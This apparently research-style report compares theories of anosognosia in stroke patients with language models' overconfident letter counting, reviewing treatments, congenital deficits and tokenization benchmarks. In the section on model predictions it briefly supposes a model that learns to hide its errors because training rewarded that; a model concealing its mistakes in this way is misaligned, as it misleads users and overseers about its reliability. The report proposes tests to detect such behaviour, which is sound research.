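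In *Shared cortical anatomy for motor awareness and motor control*, Berti, Bottini and colleagues (2005) mapped the brain damage in right-hemisphere patients who insisted that they could move their paralysed limbs. Denial was associated with damage to areas that plan and carry out movements, especially two premotor areas, and to the cortex that receives sensation from the body. According to Formica and colleagues, the damage overlapped in the dorsal premotor cortex in 94 percent of the patients who had both anosognosia and neglect. Patients with neglect alone also had the parietal damage typical of neglect, but not this frontal damage. Berti told the journalist Sandra Blakeslee (*Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem of the Mind*) that a related region, the supplementary motor area, was less affected or unaffected. That could explain how these patients still form intentions.

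Berti and colleagues concluded that the brain may monitor a function with the same network that performs it. Karnath and colleagues, cited by Formica and colleagues, found a different critical site. In their study, 62 percent of patients with anosognosia had damage to the posterior insula, an area deep in the side of the brain. It is hard to reconcile the two findings by comparing percentages, because a large stroke damages many neighbouring areas at once, some of which may not contribute to the symptom.

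A comparator could also become unreliable without direct damage. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* (2014) found that people who trained with noisy visual feedback became worse at detecting errors in their own movements. Erratic signals from a weak arm might have a similar effect.

All comparator theories have trouble explaining what happens between movements. A comparator can explain why a patient misjudges a particular attempt, but not why the same patient, who fell out of bed in the morning, still expects to walk in the afternoon. It also does not explain why some patients deny weakness when an examiner asks whether either arm is weak, but answer differently when asked whether the arm is "ever naughty". A single comparator cannot explain why a patient knows about a paralysed leg but not a paralysed arm. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou suggest that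 there may be several comparators, one for each function.

An unusual case suggests that timing also matters for other movement problems. *On-line anosognosia* (Shenker, Wylie and colleagues, 2004) describes a man with chorea, a disorder that causes involuntary jerks. He had no sensory loss, but he was unaware of the jerks while they happened. He recognised them when he watched a delayed video of himself, so his unawareness was not a general refusal to accept that he had the disorder.

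### A system cut off from awareness

Susan McGlynn and Daniel Schacter proposed in 1989 that separate brain modules handle functions such as language, memory and perception, and that a person becomes aware of a module's output only when a further system receives it. This awareness system responds to large changes from a module's resting state. If brain damage cuts its link to a faulty module, it receives nothing, just as it would from a healthy module at rest, so the patient notices no problem. The links to other modules still work, so the patient can be well aware of other deficits. Damage to the awareness system itself would make a patient unaware of all their deficits.

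Schacter (1990), in *Toward a Cognitive Neuropsychology of Awareness*, calls theories of this kind first-order accounts, because they assume that a single system generates awareness in many domains and that damage has disrupted it or cut it off. Second-order accounts do not assume damage to any shared system. For example, Bisiach and colleagues suggested in 1985 that each perceptual or cognitive module has its own monitor. McGlynn and Schacter thought this explained selective unawareness well, but not why some patients with head injuries fail to notice that their personality has changed, since personality does not belong to any one module.

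If the disconnection model is right, some patients should have information about their deficit that they cannot report. *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness* looked for this in 12 patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia. Five behaved in ways that did not match their denials, which the study counted as implicit awareness. Lack of implicit awareness in the others was associated with damage to white matter, the brain's wiring, in front of the basal ganglia. Brain scans also support some role for disconnection, but *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* linked unawareness to breaks in three separate networks, a more complicated pattern than a single cut between the motor system and awareness.

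In an older version of the theory, Norman Geschwind (1965) proposed that right-hemisphere damage stops information about the left arm from reaching the speech areas in the left hemisphere. Patients should then be able to show by pointing what they cannot say, but there is little evidence that they can. They should also accept the paralysis once told about it, because speech goes straight to the left hemisphere. Daini (2019), in *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients*, revived the idea, proposing that the right hemisphere is cut off from an "interpreter" in the left.

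McGlynn and Schacter's own model faces a similar objection. It explains why a patient who gets no information from the motor system does not notice the paralysis. But the patient can still learn of it from a doctor, because hearing and language remain connected to awareness, and the model does not explain why being told has so little effect.

### Errors that leave self-knowledge unchanged

Patients may remain unaware of a deficit because they notice evidence of it but do not retain it. The Cognitive Awareness Model, which grew out of work on Alzheimer's disease, includes a long-term store of knowledge about one's own abilities. A comparator checks each performance against this store and normally updates it after repeated failures. Hulbig describes the model as one in which the comparator fails, and emotional factors may add to the problem. The model also allows for a patient whose comparator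 works but whose store no longer changes. This patient notices each mistake, then returns to an outdated view of what they can do.

Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala (2002) described a 27-year-old man who fits this account closely. More than a year after a severe head injury, he still did not know that his left side was paralysed. When the examiner asked him to lift his left arm and leg, he strained to lift them and said with apparent surprise, "oh, dear me, it's not moving". His awareness improved only temporarily.

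In a 1985 group study of Alzheimer's disease, Reisberg and colleagues interviewed 25 patients and their spouses. As the disease advanced, patients rated their own memory problems as less and less severe, although tests showed them getting worse. They still judged their spouses' memory accurately. Reisberg and colleagues took this as a sign of denial, but McGlynn and Schacter pointed out that outdated knowledge would produce the same result. Patients relying on old opinions would still be right about their spouses, whose memory had changed little, but would overestimate their own.

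The network analysis by Kletenik and colleagues also suggests a role for memory. According to Neuroscience News, it covered 267 lesions that had caused vision loss or weakness, in patients who were aware of their deficit and patients who were not. The network common to both kinds of unawareness centred on the precuneus and the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories. The researchers worked out each lesion's connections from scans of healthy people, so the result shows which networks the damaged area normally belongs to, not which connections the patient had lost.

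Poor memory cannot fully explain why patients' self-knowledge fails to change. Patients with severe amnesia from hippocampal damage can judge their own memory accurately, whereas those with amnesia from Korsakoff syndrome, a disorder that usually follows long-term alcohol misuse, often deny the problem. The theory also does not apply to patients who never notice the failed movement, as in the rubber-hand experiment.

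### An odd experience and a failure to reject it

*Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions* (Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart) uses a theory of delusions, such as the belief that an impostor has replaced a relative, to explain anosognosia. The first factor is a fault that makes the false belief seem plausible. In a paralysed patient this could be missing sensation or an illusory feeling that the arm has moved. The second factor is an impaired ability to evaluate beliefs, so the patient cannot reject the false one despite the evidence. A person with only the first factor might feel the arm move, look at it and conclude that the feeling was wrong.

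Two-factor theory explains why the belief arises, why it persists, and why sensory loss can occur without anosognosia, which is a problem for simple versions of discovery theory. Its weak point is the second factor. *Delusions in the Two-Factor Theory* (Lancellotta and Bortolotti, 2020) compares two influential versions of the theory that agree on the first factor but not on what the second is. Unless researchers can measure the second factor separately, it may only restate that the patient does not change their mind.

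The ABC model, from 2004, was meant to be more specific. *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* explains that Vocat and colleagues used it to interpret the results of their study of stroke patients. A stands for appreciation of the deficit, which depends on sensation and attention. Poor appreciation causes lasting unawareness only if the patient also has trouble with belief (B) or with checking (C), the processes by which people verify what they think about themselves.

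Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues (2009), in *Reality monitoring in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, tested one kind of checking called reality monitoring, the ability to tell whether a remembered event happened or was imagined. In their first experiment, participants read a word such as "pen" and then either saw a drawing of the object or imagined one inside an empty circle. Later they had to identify the words they had studied and say whether they had seen or imagined each drawing. The ten patients with anosognosia did significantly worse than seven paralysed patients without it and 20 healthy people. The drawings had nothing to do with movement, so a faulty motor comparator alone could not explain the result.

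The second experiment in *The role of reality monitoring in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, by Jenkinson and colleagues, used actions such as pointing to the door, which participants performed, imagined or watched. The results cover only three patients with anosognosia, six paralysed patients without it and 20 healthy people. The patients with anosognosia again did worst, but the six who knew they were paralysed also did worse than the healthy group.

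The statistical result for the two patient groups in that experiment was fragile. Pairing each of the three patients in one group with each of the six in the other gives 18 pairs, and the reported test statistic means that the patient with anosognosia did better in only one of them. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one more pair had gone the other way, it would have been about 0.1. The experiment with drawings is stronger, but it shows only that poor reality monitoring and anosognosia occur together, and a large stroke could cause both.

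### Motivated denial

Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued in the 1950s that patients deny an illness to protect themselves from it. Langer and Bogousslavsky rank this among the most influential explanations of anosognosia. Weinstein and Kahn asked relatives and friends what patients had been like before the stroke. The patients with anosognosia had apparently been more likely to cope with difficulties by denying them, and to treat illness as a personal failing. But the relatives and friends already knew how the patient was behaving, which could have biased their memories. Three later studies that used systematic questionnaires found no distinctive personality in patients with anosognosia.

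A case that Stengel and Steele published in 1946 is particularly hard for the theory to explain. Their patient had been paralysed in both legs for years and knew it, but began to deny it after a brain haemorrhage. If the patient had needed protection from the knowledge, the denial should have started with the paralysis. People paralysed by damage outside the brain almost never deny their paralysis, although it can be just as disabling. Motives therefore do not produce anosognosia without some contribution from brain damage.

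Psychological motives may still play a part in patients whose brain damage has made denial possible. Gainotti describes a proposal by Turnbull and Solms that right-hemisphere damage impairs the regulation of emotion, so that patients cannot tolerate the distress that awareness would bring. One patient said after recovering that she had kept hoping she could move. Emotion also affects awareness in experiments, but not always in a way that fits self-protection. Gainotti reports that negative comments such as "This is wrong" improved patients' awareness of their paralysis, whereas praise had no effect. If patients deny a deficit to avoid distress, one would expect criticism to strengthen the denial.

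### Several conditions with one name

Most researchers no longer expect one of these theories to replace the others, partly because the best evidence for each comes from different patients, and each could be right about those patients. The rubber-hand study tested people who claimed to have moved, the evidence about outdated self-knowledge comes mostly from people with memory loss, and some patients who lost vision may never have discovered the loss.

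The lesions differ as well. In the study of 12 patients with anosognosia, three became more aware of the paralysis when they tried to move. Lacking this "emergent" awareness was associated with damage to the cortex, including frontal areas, the insula and the temporal and parietal lobes, and not with the white-matter damage linked to a lack of implicit awareness. Vocat and colleagues also found that the relevant damage was spread across many regions, and suggested that different patients have different combinations of problems with sensation, attention, memory and error monitoring. Jenkinson and colleagues also conclude that different deficits can combine to produce the same clinical result.

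A simpler theory is that unawareness is a single condition that varies in severity. This may explain some of the differences between patients, but severity alone cannot explain why one patient is aware of paralysis and not neglect while another shows the reverse. Gainotti describes a scale of this kind, on which some patients cannot grasp that they have a disability, some recognise it when a problem arises, and some can anticipate problems.

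### What the theories predict for a language model

The theories are about patients, so the predictions in the table below are this report's own inferences about a model that miscounts the letters in a word and stands by its answer.

| Theory | What the model would need | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | No internal sign that it lacks the letters | Confidence stays high on miscounted words until the model sees its answers marked | Confidence is already lower on those words |
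| Comparator | An expected result and a check of the output against it | The model accepts a wrong output as its own success but rejects the same output from someone else | It rejects both equally often |
| Disconnection | Information about its errors that does not reach the readout | A linear probe separates right from wrong counts better than stated confidence does | The probe does no better |
| Cognitive Awareness Model | A record of recent errors and a separate estimate of its own ability | The model admits each error, but its forecasts for similar words stay high | Its forecasts fall after errors |
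| Two factors | Misleading evidence of success and a separate process for evaluating claims | False claims persist only in models that also evaluate evidence badly on other subjects | They persist in models that evaluate evidence well |
| Motivated denial | A tendency to hide errors, learned because training rewarded it | A change in the reward changes what the model admits, but not its accuracy | Admissions stay the same |

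The comparator test copies the rubber-hand experiment. A researcher could ask a model to write a word with exactly three r's, replace its output with a word that has two, and ask whether it succeeded. In the other condition, the researcher would present the same word as somebody else's attempt. If the model accepts the word only when it appears to be its own, the instruction to produce three r's probably influenced its answer more than the word's actual letters did. The model should be able to count the letters of the substituted word correctly in a neutral setting, since otherwise it might accept the word in both conditions because it can't count them.

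The test of the Cognitive Awareness Model has to take place within one conversation, because a language model's weights do not normally change between conversations. If the language model repeats its old forecast the next day, that doesn't show how it handles evidence. Training data complicates the test of discovery theory, since text about letter counting could teach a language model to be cautious about the whole task. The useful comparison is therefore between words whose letters it counts correctly and words whose letters it miscounts.

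Discovery theory, disconnection and motivated denial all predict that a model will state high confidence in wrong counts, so overconfidence alone can't distinguish between these rows of the table. A probe helps to separate them, because disconnection and denial both require the model to hold some information about its errors, and discovery theory does not. If the probe detects such information, changing what training rewards could show whether the model has learned to withhold it or has never learned to use it.

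## How people find out about a deficit

The falling rates in the study by Vocat and colleagues suggest that most patients who are unaware of their paralysis soon after a stroke become aware of it without special treatment. Treatments are therefore hard to judge, because a patient who improves after one might have improved anyway. Even so, the treatment studies give some idea of what can make patients aware of their paralysis when ordinary experience has not.

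### Knowing, noticing and foreseeing

Rehabilitation specialists distinguish three levels of awareness, which Gainotti traces to work by Crosson and colleagues in 1989 and by Toglia and Kirk in 2000. Intellectual awareness is knowing that one has a deficit and what it prevents. Emergent awareness is noticing a failure as it happens. Anticipatory awareness is foreseeing a failure early enough to avoid it or to do the task another way. A language model's behaviour can be sorted in the same way:

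| Level | A patient with a paralysed arm | A model that miscounts letters |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | Says that the arm is paralysed and that this rules out two-handed tasks | States that its input obscures letters, so its counts may be wrong |
| Emergent | Tries to clap and notices that only one hand moved | Notices the mistake while working through the word |
| Anticipatory | Asks for help before trying to carry a tray | Spells the word out before counting, or states a low chance of success |

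Patients do not always gain these levels of awareness in order. In *Modulating Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, D'Imperio, Bulgarelli and colleagues use "emergent awareness" for patients who report the deficit while attempting an action, and note that this residual awareness can occur alongside an explicit denial of paralysis. Such patients notice a failure without knowing that they are paralysed. Other patients accept the diagnosis but not its consequences. ED, an 88-year-old woman whose treatment is described below, agreed that she must have had a stroke because "the doctors are the experts", but later said, "even with the stroke, I can still walk".

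### Watching oneself on video

Lifting the paralysed arm into an unaware patient's view and showing that it does not move usually fails to convince them. It failed with LM, a 76-year-old woman whose left side was completely paralysed but who reported walking around the ward and washing and dressing herself (Fotopoulou, Rudd, Holmes and Kopelman, 2009; summarised in *Restoring awareness*, Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014). The researchers filmed her answering questions about her paralysis and played her a 90-second clip. She immediately said she had not been realistic and that the video had changed her mind. She was still aware of the paralysis a month later. Her other test scores had not changed, except that she now rated herself as more depressed.

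In the video, unlike in a bedside demonstration, LM saw herself from the outside, as she would see another person, and was not trying to move while she watched. The rubber-hand experiment suggests why the second difference might matter, since patients misjudged a motionless hand more often when they intended to move it. To separate the two explanations, Besharati (2015), in *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke*, recommends comparing video with a mirror, in which patients see themselves from the outside while they try to move.

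The researchers acknowledged that LM might have been about to recover anyway, because she was treated so soon after her stroke. Besharati's thesis describes two more patients, whose cases also appeared in *Another perspective on anosognosia* (2014). One of them, ED, took part in five video sessions. Before and after each session, the examiner asked her ten questions and scored her unawareness from 0 to 10. In an earlier study, paralysed patients with anosognosia had averaged 5.6 on this scale, and those without it 1.0. Two of ED's starting scores appear as ranges because the thesis describes them only in relation to that earlier group.

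| Days since stroke | Limb discussed | Score before video | Score after video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Arm | 8 | 4.5 |
| 20 | Arm | 5.6 to 7 | 1 |
| 41 | Leg | Over 7 | 4 |
| 42 | Leg | 6 | 4 |
| 57 | Leg | 5 | 1 |

Every session lowered the score, but much of the improvement was lost before the next one. The day after the second session, ED's score for the arm was back to 5. She remembered the session and could describe the insight she had gained, so simple forgetting does not explain the relapse. By day 41 her arm score had fallen to 0 with no further arm sessions, which looks more like spontaneous recovery than a delayed effect of the video. She was still unaware that her leg was paralyzed, and this began to change only when the sessions dealt with the leg directly. On day 82 she was aware of the paralysis in both her arm and her leg.

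After the second session, ED cried and said, "I feel sad because I can't move it." Hearing the same ten questions repeatedly could have taught her which answers the examiner wanted, but her distress suggests that she was not just giving those answers.

The other patient, FG, was a 70-year-old man who still denied his paralysis almost three months after his stroke, so a spontaneous recovery in the week of treatment was less likely. In a single session on day 89, he watched a video of himself and, half an hour later, one of another paralysed patient. When the examiner paused the first video and asked whether he agreed with what he had said in it, he replied that his arm and leg were not working well. But he was not fully convinced, because when asked whether he could lift his leg, he said, "Yes, I can, but in the video the leg did not move."

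FG rated his own abilities more realistically straight after the session, but the change was statistically significant only two weeks later, and only for two-handed actions. By then, his score for these actions on the VATA-m, which compares a patient's ratings with a carer's, had fallen from 22 to 12 out of 24, or from severe to moderate unawareness. His neglect had not improved, so better attention to the left side probably does not explain the change. Besharati had no control condition for either patient, and both were also receiving ordinary rehabilitation and emotional support.

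*Knowing and not knowing* (Allum, Whittaker and Green, 2025) describes a fourth case, DT, a man in his fifties with persistent anosognosia after a large bleed in the right hemisphere. Video feedback had a dramatic effect on him too, but his unawareness came back completely. Gainotti adds that the sessions distressed DT so much that he tried to avoid further treatment.

### Awareness that returns without new evidence

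Unlike video, caloric vestibular stimulation gives patients no new evidence about their paralysis. It involves running cold or warm water into the ear canal, which stimulates the balance organs and, through them, the brain. *Remission of anosognosia for right hemiplegia and neglect after caloric vestibular stimulation* describes a patient with left-hemisphere damage whose anosognosia and neglect improved dramatically after the procedure. His other deficits, including aphasia, did not change. According to Simioni and colleagues, his anosognosia score fell from 3, the most severe, to 0, and the effect lasted two days.

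Researchers have reported similar remissions since the 1980s, and Besharati and colleagues describe them as temporary. They also induced negative feelings in 11 patients with anosognosia, using a method unrelated to the paralysis, and the patients temporarily became more aware of their paralysis.

These results are hard to explain if patients are unaware only because they lack good enough evidence. Water in the ear and an unrelated bad mood give patients no information about whether they can move an arm. The stimulation might help patients use evidence they already have, for instance by drawing their attention to the left side of the body. In that case, a lack of information would be only part of the problem, and a treatment that supplied more information would help some patients much more than others.

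### Learning from failed attempts

Patients with a paralysed arm fail at everyday tasks all the time, yet many remain unaware of the paralysis. One reason is that a failure can be explained in other ways. The patient ED said that she could get out of bed but that the staff had put up bars to stop her. She said of her inability to walk, "There is nothing wrong with my body, it's the chair."

In a 2015 pilot study, Moro and colleagues built a training programme around such failures. Four patients with long-standing anosognosia attempted specific actions, analysed their own strategies and errors, and discussed why the attempts had failed. All four became more aware of their paralysis, and follow-up tests supported the result. The discussion was probably important, since the patients had already failed many times without it, but the study had no group that attempted the actions without discussing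 them.

Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, searched two databases for treatment studies published since 2006 and included nine. They concluded that video self-observation and error-based training led to more lasting improvement than treatments designed for neglect. One neglect treatment is prism adaptation, in which a patient practises reaching while wearing glasses that shift the scene to one side. In a single patient, it improved neglect but left anosognosia unchanged.

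The direction of this conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The nine studies include 24 patients, eight of whom took part in an experiment on emotion rather than a course of treatment. None of the studies was a randomised trial. The evidence for video comes from four patients and the evidence for error training from another four, compared with six who received treatments designed for neglect. The review also counts DT among the patients who improved gradually with repeated video, although its table records his relapse. It describes LM's recovery as permanent based on a one-month follow-up. Single cases with dramatic results are also easier to publish than those in which nothing changed.

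### Tokenization is not an injury

The main objection to comparing these patients with language models is that nothing has damaged the model. ED had walked for most of her 88 years, so her belief that she could walk was true until the stroke. A tokenizer is part of a model's design, so the model's overconfidence about spelling cannot be an outdated memory of what it used to do.

The objection is correct, and it rules out some explanations. A theory in which patients rely on knowledge of their former abilities can apply to a model only in a changed form. Most of the text a model learns from was written by people who can see letters and count them easily. A model that is overconfident about letters may have learned an expectation that is true of those people but was never true of the model. Treatments that restore a patient's earlier awareness also have no direct equivalent for models.

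The more relevant comparison is with people who have lacked an ability since birth rather than lost it. Many of them go years without realising that anything is missing.

### Deficits that people are born with

About 8 percent of men with northern European ancestry, and about one woman in 200, have an inherited difficulty telling reds from greens. The English chemist John Dalton was one of them, but he did not know it until he was 26. In a 1794 lecture, he recalled that when he asked people whether a flower was blue or pink, they generally thought he was joking. He suspected that other people were naming some colours badly. In autumn 1792, he happened to look at a geranium by candlelight. It had looked sky-blue to him by day, but now it looked red. He asked his friends to look at it too, and only his brother, who had the same condition, saw such a change.

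Dalton had years of evidence before 1792, but he could explain each disagreement about colour as a joke or a poor choice of words. The geranium was harder to explain away because only the light had changed, and other people could look at the same flower with him.

How soon people find out probably depends on how often the deficit causes trouble. Steward and Cole surveyed 102 people with abnormal colour vision in 1989. Nearly 90 percent of those who lacked one of the three types of colour receptor reported difficulty with everyday tasks involving colour, compared with at most two-thirds of those who had all three types but one abnormal. People can report a difficulty without knowing its cause, but those who never have difficulty have little reason to look for a deficit.

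Congenital anosmia, the absence of a sense of smell from birth, can stay hidden because children copy other people's reactions. A child who holds their nose near a rubbish bin and says that roses smell lovely gives no sign of a problem. Many people with the condition find out only in later childhood or adolescence. The most revealing situations are smells with no visible source, such as a gas leak, because everyone else reacts but the child has no visible cue to respond to.

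Aphantasia, the inability to form mental images, is even easier to miss, since nobody can see anyone else's mental images. In 1880 Francis Galton reported that many of the scientists he asked about "mental imagery" thought the phrase was only a figure of speech. He compared them to a colour-blind man who has not yet discovered his defect. In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues described 21 people who had lacked visual imagery all their lives. They typically found out in their teens or twenties, when a conversation or something they read made them realise that other people meant it almost literally when they talked about "seeing" things in the mind's eye.

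Zeman's participants had contacted the researchers after recognising their own experience in a magazine article. Their accounts can show when and how people discover aphantasia, but not how many never do, because those people would not have written in. To count them, researchers would have to recruit people without reference to the condition, ask them whether they thought they had it, and then test them.

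A stroke patient can in principle compare a paralysed arm with how it worked before the stroke. People with a lifelong gap have no earlier state to compare with, so they can discover it only from other people or from a pattern of failures that is hard to explain in any other way. David Levine proposed something similar about stroke in his discovery theory, but the theory doesn't easily explain why some patients keep denying a paralysis after others have told them about it. Most people with a congenital deficit accept it fairly readily once they have seen a clear test. Congenital deficits are therefore more useful for explaining why a gap goes unnoticed, and anosognosia is more useful for explaining why evidence of a gap may have no effect.

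### Where this comparison also fails

A model's gap is less complete than congenital anosmia. A person with anosmia cannot smell a rose however it is presented, but a model can receive a word's letters one by one if they are separated by spaces. In this respect tokenization is more like colour-vision deficiency, where a driver who cannot easily tell red from green can still use the position of the traffic light. The spaces could also help a model discover its gap, as the candle helped Dalton discover his. If the model counts a word's letters with and without spaces and gets different answers, it has evidence that the format affects its counts.

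But Dalton could remember the geranium for the rest of his life. A model that detects the discrepancy in one conversation normally has no record of it in the next unless someone supplies one. People with congenital deficits can also learn from a mistake once they have seen it. Researchers have to test whether a model can do the same.

Models have an advantage over people because their training text can describe a gap before it causes them to make a mistake, whereas a colour-blind child is not born knowing about colour blindness. However, a colour-vision test assesses the person taking it, while an article about models miscounting letters describes the models that existed when it was written. A newer model that repeats the article may therefore be describing a weakness it no longer has.

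## What subword tokens hide: tests of spelling and counting

Newer models have improved greatly on some letter tasks and hardly at all on others. Several open-weight models can now state a word's length or check whether it contains a given letter almost perfectly, but they nearly always fail to return the text between two character positions in a long document. Researchers disagree about how many of these errors come from tokenization.

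### The early tests

Many language models were bad at counting letters in 2024. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) had eight models count every letter in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o did best but made a mistake on 17 percent of the words, and most of the others failed on more than half. Errors were much more common when a letter appeared more than once in a word.

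*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested freely available models with 7 to 132 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on a wider range of tasks. Several tasks came in two versions, one for letters and one for words. In examples from *StochasTok* (2025), adding "b" after every "e" in "there" gives "thebreb", and adding "is" after every "the" in "the sky is blue" gives "the is sky is blue". A model that succeeds with words has understood the instruction, so if it fails with letters, its difficulty is in handling letters. The models spelled words out very well but often could not edit them. Command-R+ had the widest gap, scoring 72.8 points lower at inserting letters than at inserting words.

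*LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) tested models on four tasks: counting how often a letter appears, finding a substring, stating a word's length and counting its distinct letters. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, counted a letter correctly 82.4 percent of the time when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it made no mistakes on any of the four tasks. Models trained to write code also got perfect results when asked to write a short Python program.

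Language models no longer generally fail at counting letters, but small models still struggle with it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small Gemma and Qwen models usually answered "1" whatever the word, while Llama models gave each possible count about equally often. A model that always answers "1" would do well on a test in which most letters occur once, so a high score on such a test does not prove that a model is counting.

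### CharBench: counting a letter and locating it

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) built a much larger test from 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. The prompt allows only a number as the answer, so a model cannot write the letters out first. Character positions start from 0.

| Task | Example | Correct answer | GPT-4o | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | "s" in "mississippi" | 4 | 89.5% | 77.3% |
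| Count distinct letters | "balloon" | 5 | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| Find the first occurrence | "e" in "cheese" | 2 | 64.7% | 43.6% |
| Find the last occurrence | "n" in "cinnamon" | 7 | 63.1% | 32.4% |

The other six models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral-7B and two large Llama models. Overall accuracy ranged from 34.7 percent for Mistral-7B to 70.7 percent for GPT-4o. All seven models are now old, so their exact scores matter less than the fact that every one was better at counting a letter than at locating it. Letter counting, the question that made the weakness famous, was the easiest of the four.

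### SyntaxBench: newer models and longer texts

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Five of its six tasks use single words, pairs or short lists, and each has one version in English and one in random strings of the same lengths. In the sixth, the model has to return the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The table gives accuracy on both kinds of text combined for five models that reasoned before answering and had four worked examples in the prompt.

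| Task | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma4-31B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Nemotron-Cascade-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the word contain this letter? | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| How long is the word? | 97.2% | 100% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 97.2% |
| Is it a palindrome? | 99.4% | 88.6% | 93.2% | 85.0% | 88.2% |
| Which string is longest? | 98.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 69.0% |
| How many single-letter edits turn one word into the other? | 89.0% | 29.8% | 39.5% | 37.5% | 34.2% |
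| What text lies between these positions? | 6.75% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0% |

The first two tasks are close to solved for models of this size. Smaller models do worse. Without reasoning, the Qwen3.5 models stated the correct length 69.8 percent of the time at 2 billion parameters, 88.0 percent at 9 billion and 95.8 percent at 27 billion.

Size did not help with the last task. GPT-OSS-20B's 6.75 percent was the best result with four examples, and the model scored only slightly higher with none (7.4 percent). The task requires keeping count over hundreds or thousands of characters, which is hard even when every letter is visible. Larni and colleagues also capped each answer at 8,192 tokens, including the reasoning. The documents averaged 2,128 characters in English and 3,593 in the random version, so a model that numbered every character could reach the limit before finishing. These models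 cannot do the task under that limit, but tokens may not be the only obstacle.

Reasoning had mixed effects. It lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at judging palindromes from 95.2 to 88.6 percent when the prompt included four examples, but raised it from 91.9 to 95.5 percent when there were none. Gemma4-31B's scores on the four easiest tasks were nearly the same with and without reasoning.

SyntaxBench tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so its lowest scores do not show what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do. A system that can run code can also avoid the problem, since each of these tasks takes only a few lines of Python. Larni and colleagues recommend using ordinary code for the two hardest tasks.

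### More tokens or longer words?

If tokens hide letters, accuracy should depend on how the tokenizer splits a word. SyntaxBench seems to show this. When models gave the length of English words without reasoning or worked examples, accuracy fell from 97.7 percent for words of one token to 46.2 percent for words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100 to 75 percent.

But words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which gives more chances to miscount. The models also got 43 of 44 one-token items right, which fits the theory poorly because a single token hides every letter of a word such as "terminal". Words with their own token are usually common, so the models may have learned their lengths in training.

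The random strings help separate the two explanations, because they match the English words in length but break into smaller pieces. They average 1.9 characters per token, against 3.2 for the English words. If more tokens made a word harder, the random strings should have been harder, but they were usually easier. With four examples, Qwen3.5-9B gave the correct length for 97 percent of the random strings and 79 percent of the English words. Across all tasks and models, 25 of 197 comparisons between the two kinds of text showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those 25.

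Word length therefore probably explains much of the fall from 97.7 to 46.2 percent, and large tokens make words harder at any given length. One exception is the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, which did better on English words (75.5 percent) than on random strings (64 percent).

CharBench also supports the token explanation for locating letters, but gives it less support for counting them. Uzan and Pinter measured how several properties of a word correlate with a correct answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. For counting a letter, the average correlation was −0.31 with the true count, −0.21 with word length and only −0.05 with the number of tokens. For locating a letter, GPT-4o's accuracy fell most clearly as the token containing the letter got longer, with correlations of about −0.25. This makes sense if a model encodes roughly which letters a token contains but not their exact positions.

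The correlation of −0.05 could combine two opposite effects. Words with more tokens are longer, which makes them harder, but at any given length their tokens are smaller, which may make them easier. If word length and number of tokens had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between number of tokens and correct counts among words of equal length would be about +0.07, which has the opposite sign but is still small. Fu and colleagues' study supports this, because errors had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.72 with letter repetition in a word, and only 0.14 to 0.30 with its number of tokens.

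### Giving a model single letters

A more direct test keeps the word and changes its tokens. Xu and Ma forced the tokenizer to give each letter of the word its own token. The models did not get better at counting letters, and some got worse, so Xu and Ma rejected tokenization as the cause of the counting errors.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) got a different result. With single-letter tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5 to 73.5 percent, but its score on CUTE fell from 68.0 to 52.7 percent. Two other models also did worse on CUTE. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) separated letters with slashes and used linear probes to detect from a model's activations whether two words rhyme. Separating the letters raised the best probe's accuracy for GPT-2 from 66.2 to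 79.1 percent.

These results are compatible, because single-letter tokens make the letters visible but also make the text unfamiliar. On 20 benchmarks, most of which have nothing to do with letters, Zheng and colleagues' three models kept 91, 79 and 62 percent of their usual performance when the text was split into single letters. Single-letter tokens therefore improve a score only if seeing the letters helps more than the unfamiliar format hurts. A model that reasons can spell the word out in a format that occurs in its training text, which may be why reasoning helped GPT-4o so much more.

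Xu and Ma's experiment shows that a model trained on subwords does not automatically count better when given letters, but it does not show what the model would have learned if trained on letters from the start.

### Models that read bytes

Byte-level models can answer that question. They receive text as bytes, the units computers use to store it, with one byte for each English letter.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte and subword models of similar design at five sizes, then trained both kinds further on a mixture that included CUTE-style tasks. The byte models scored over 99 percent on CUTE at every size, and the subword models scored between 70 and 81 percent. Byte models take more steps to process the same text, but this extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gap. The smallest byte model (200 million parameters) scored 99.2 percent, while the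 largest subword model (3 billion) scored 80.8 percent despite using roughly three times as much computation on the same text.

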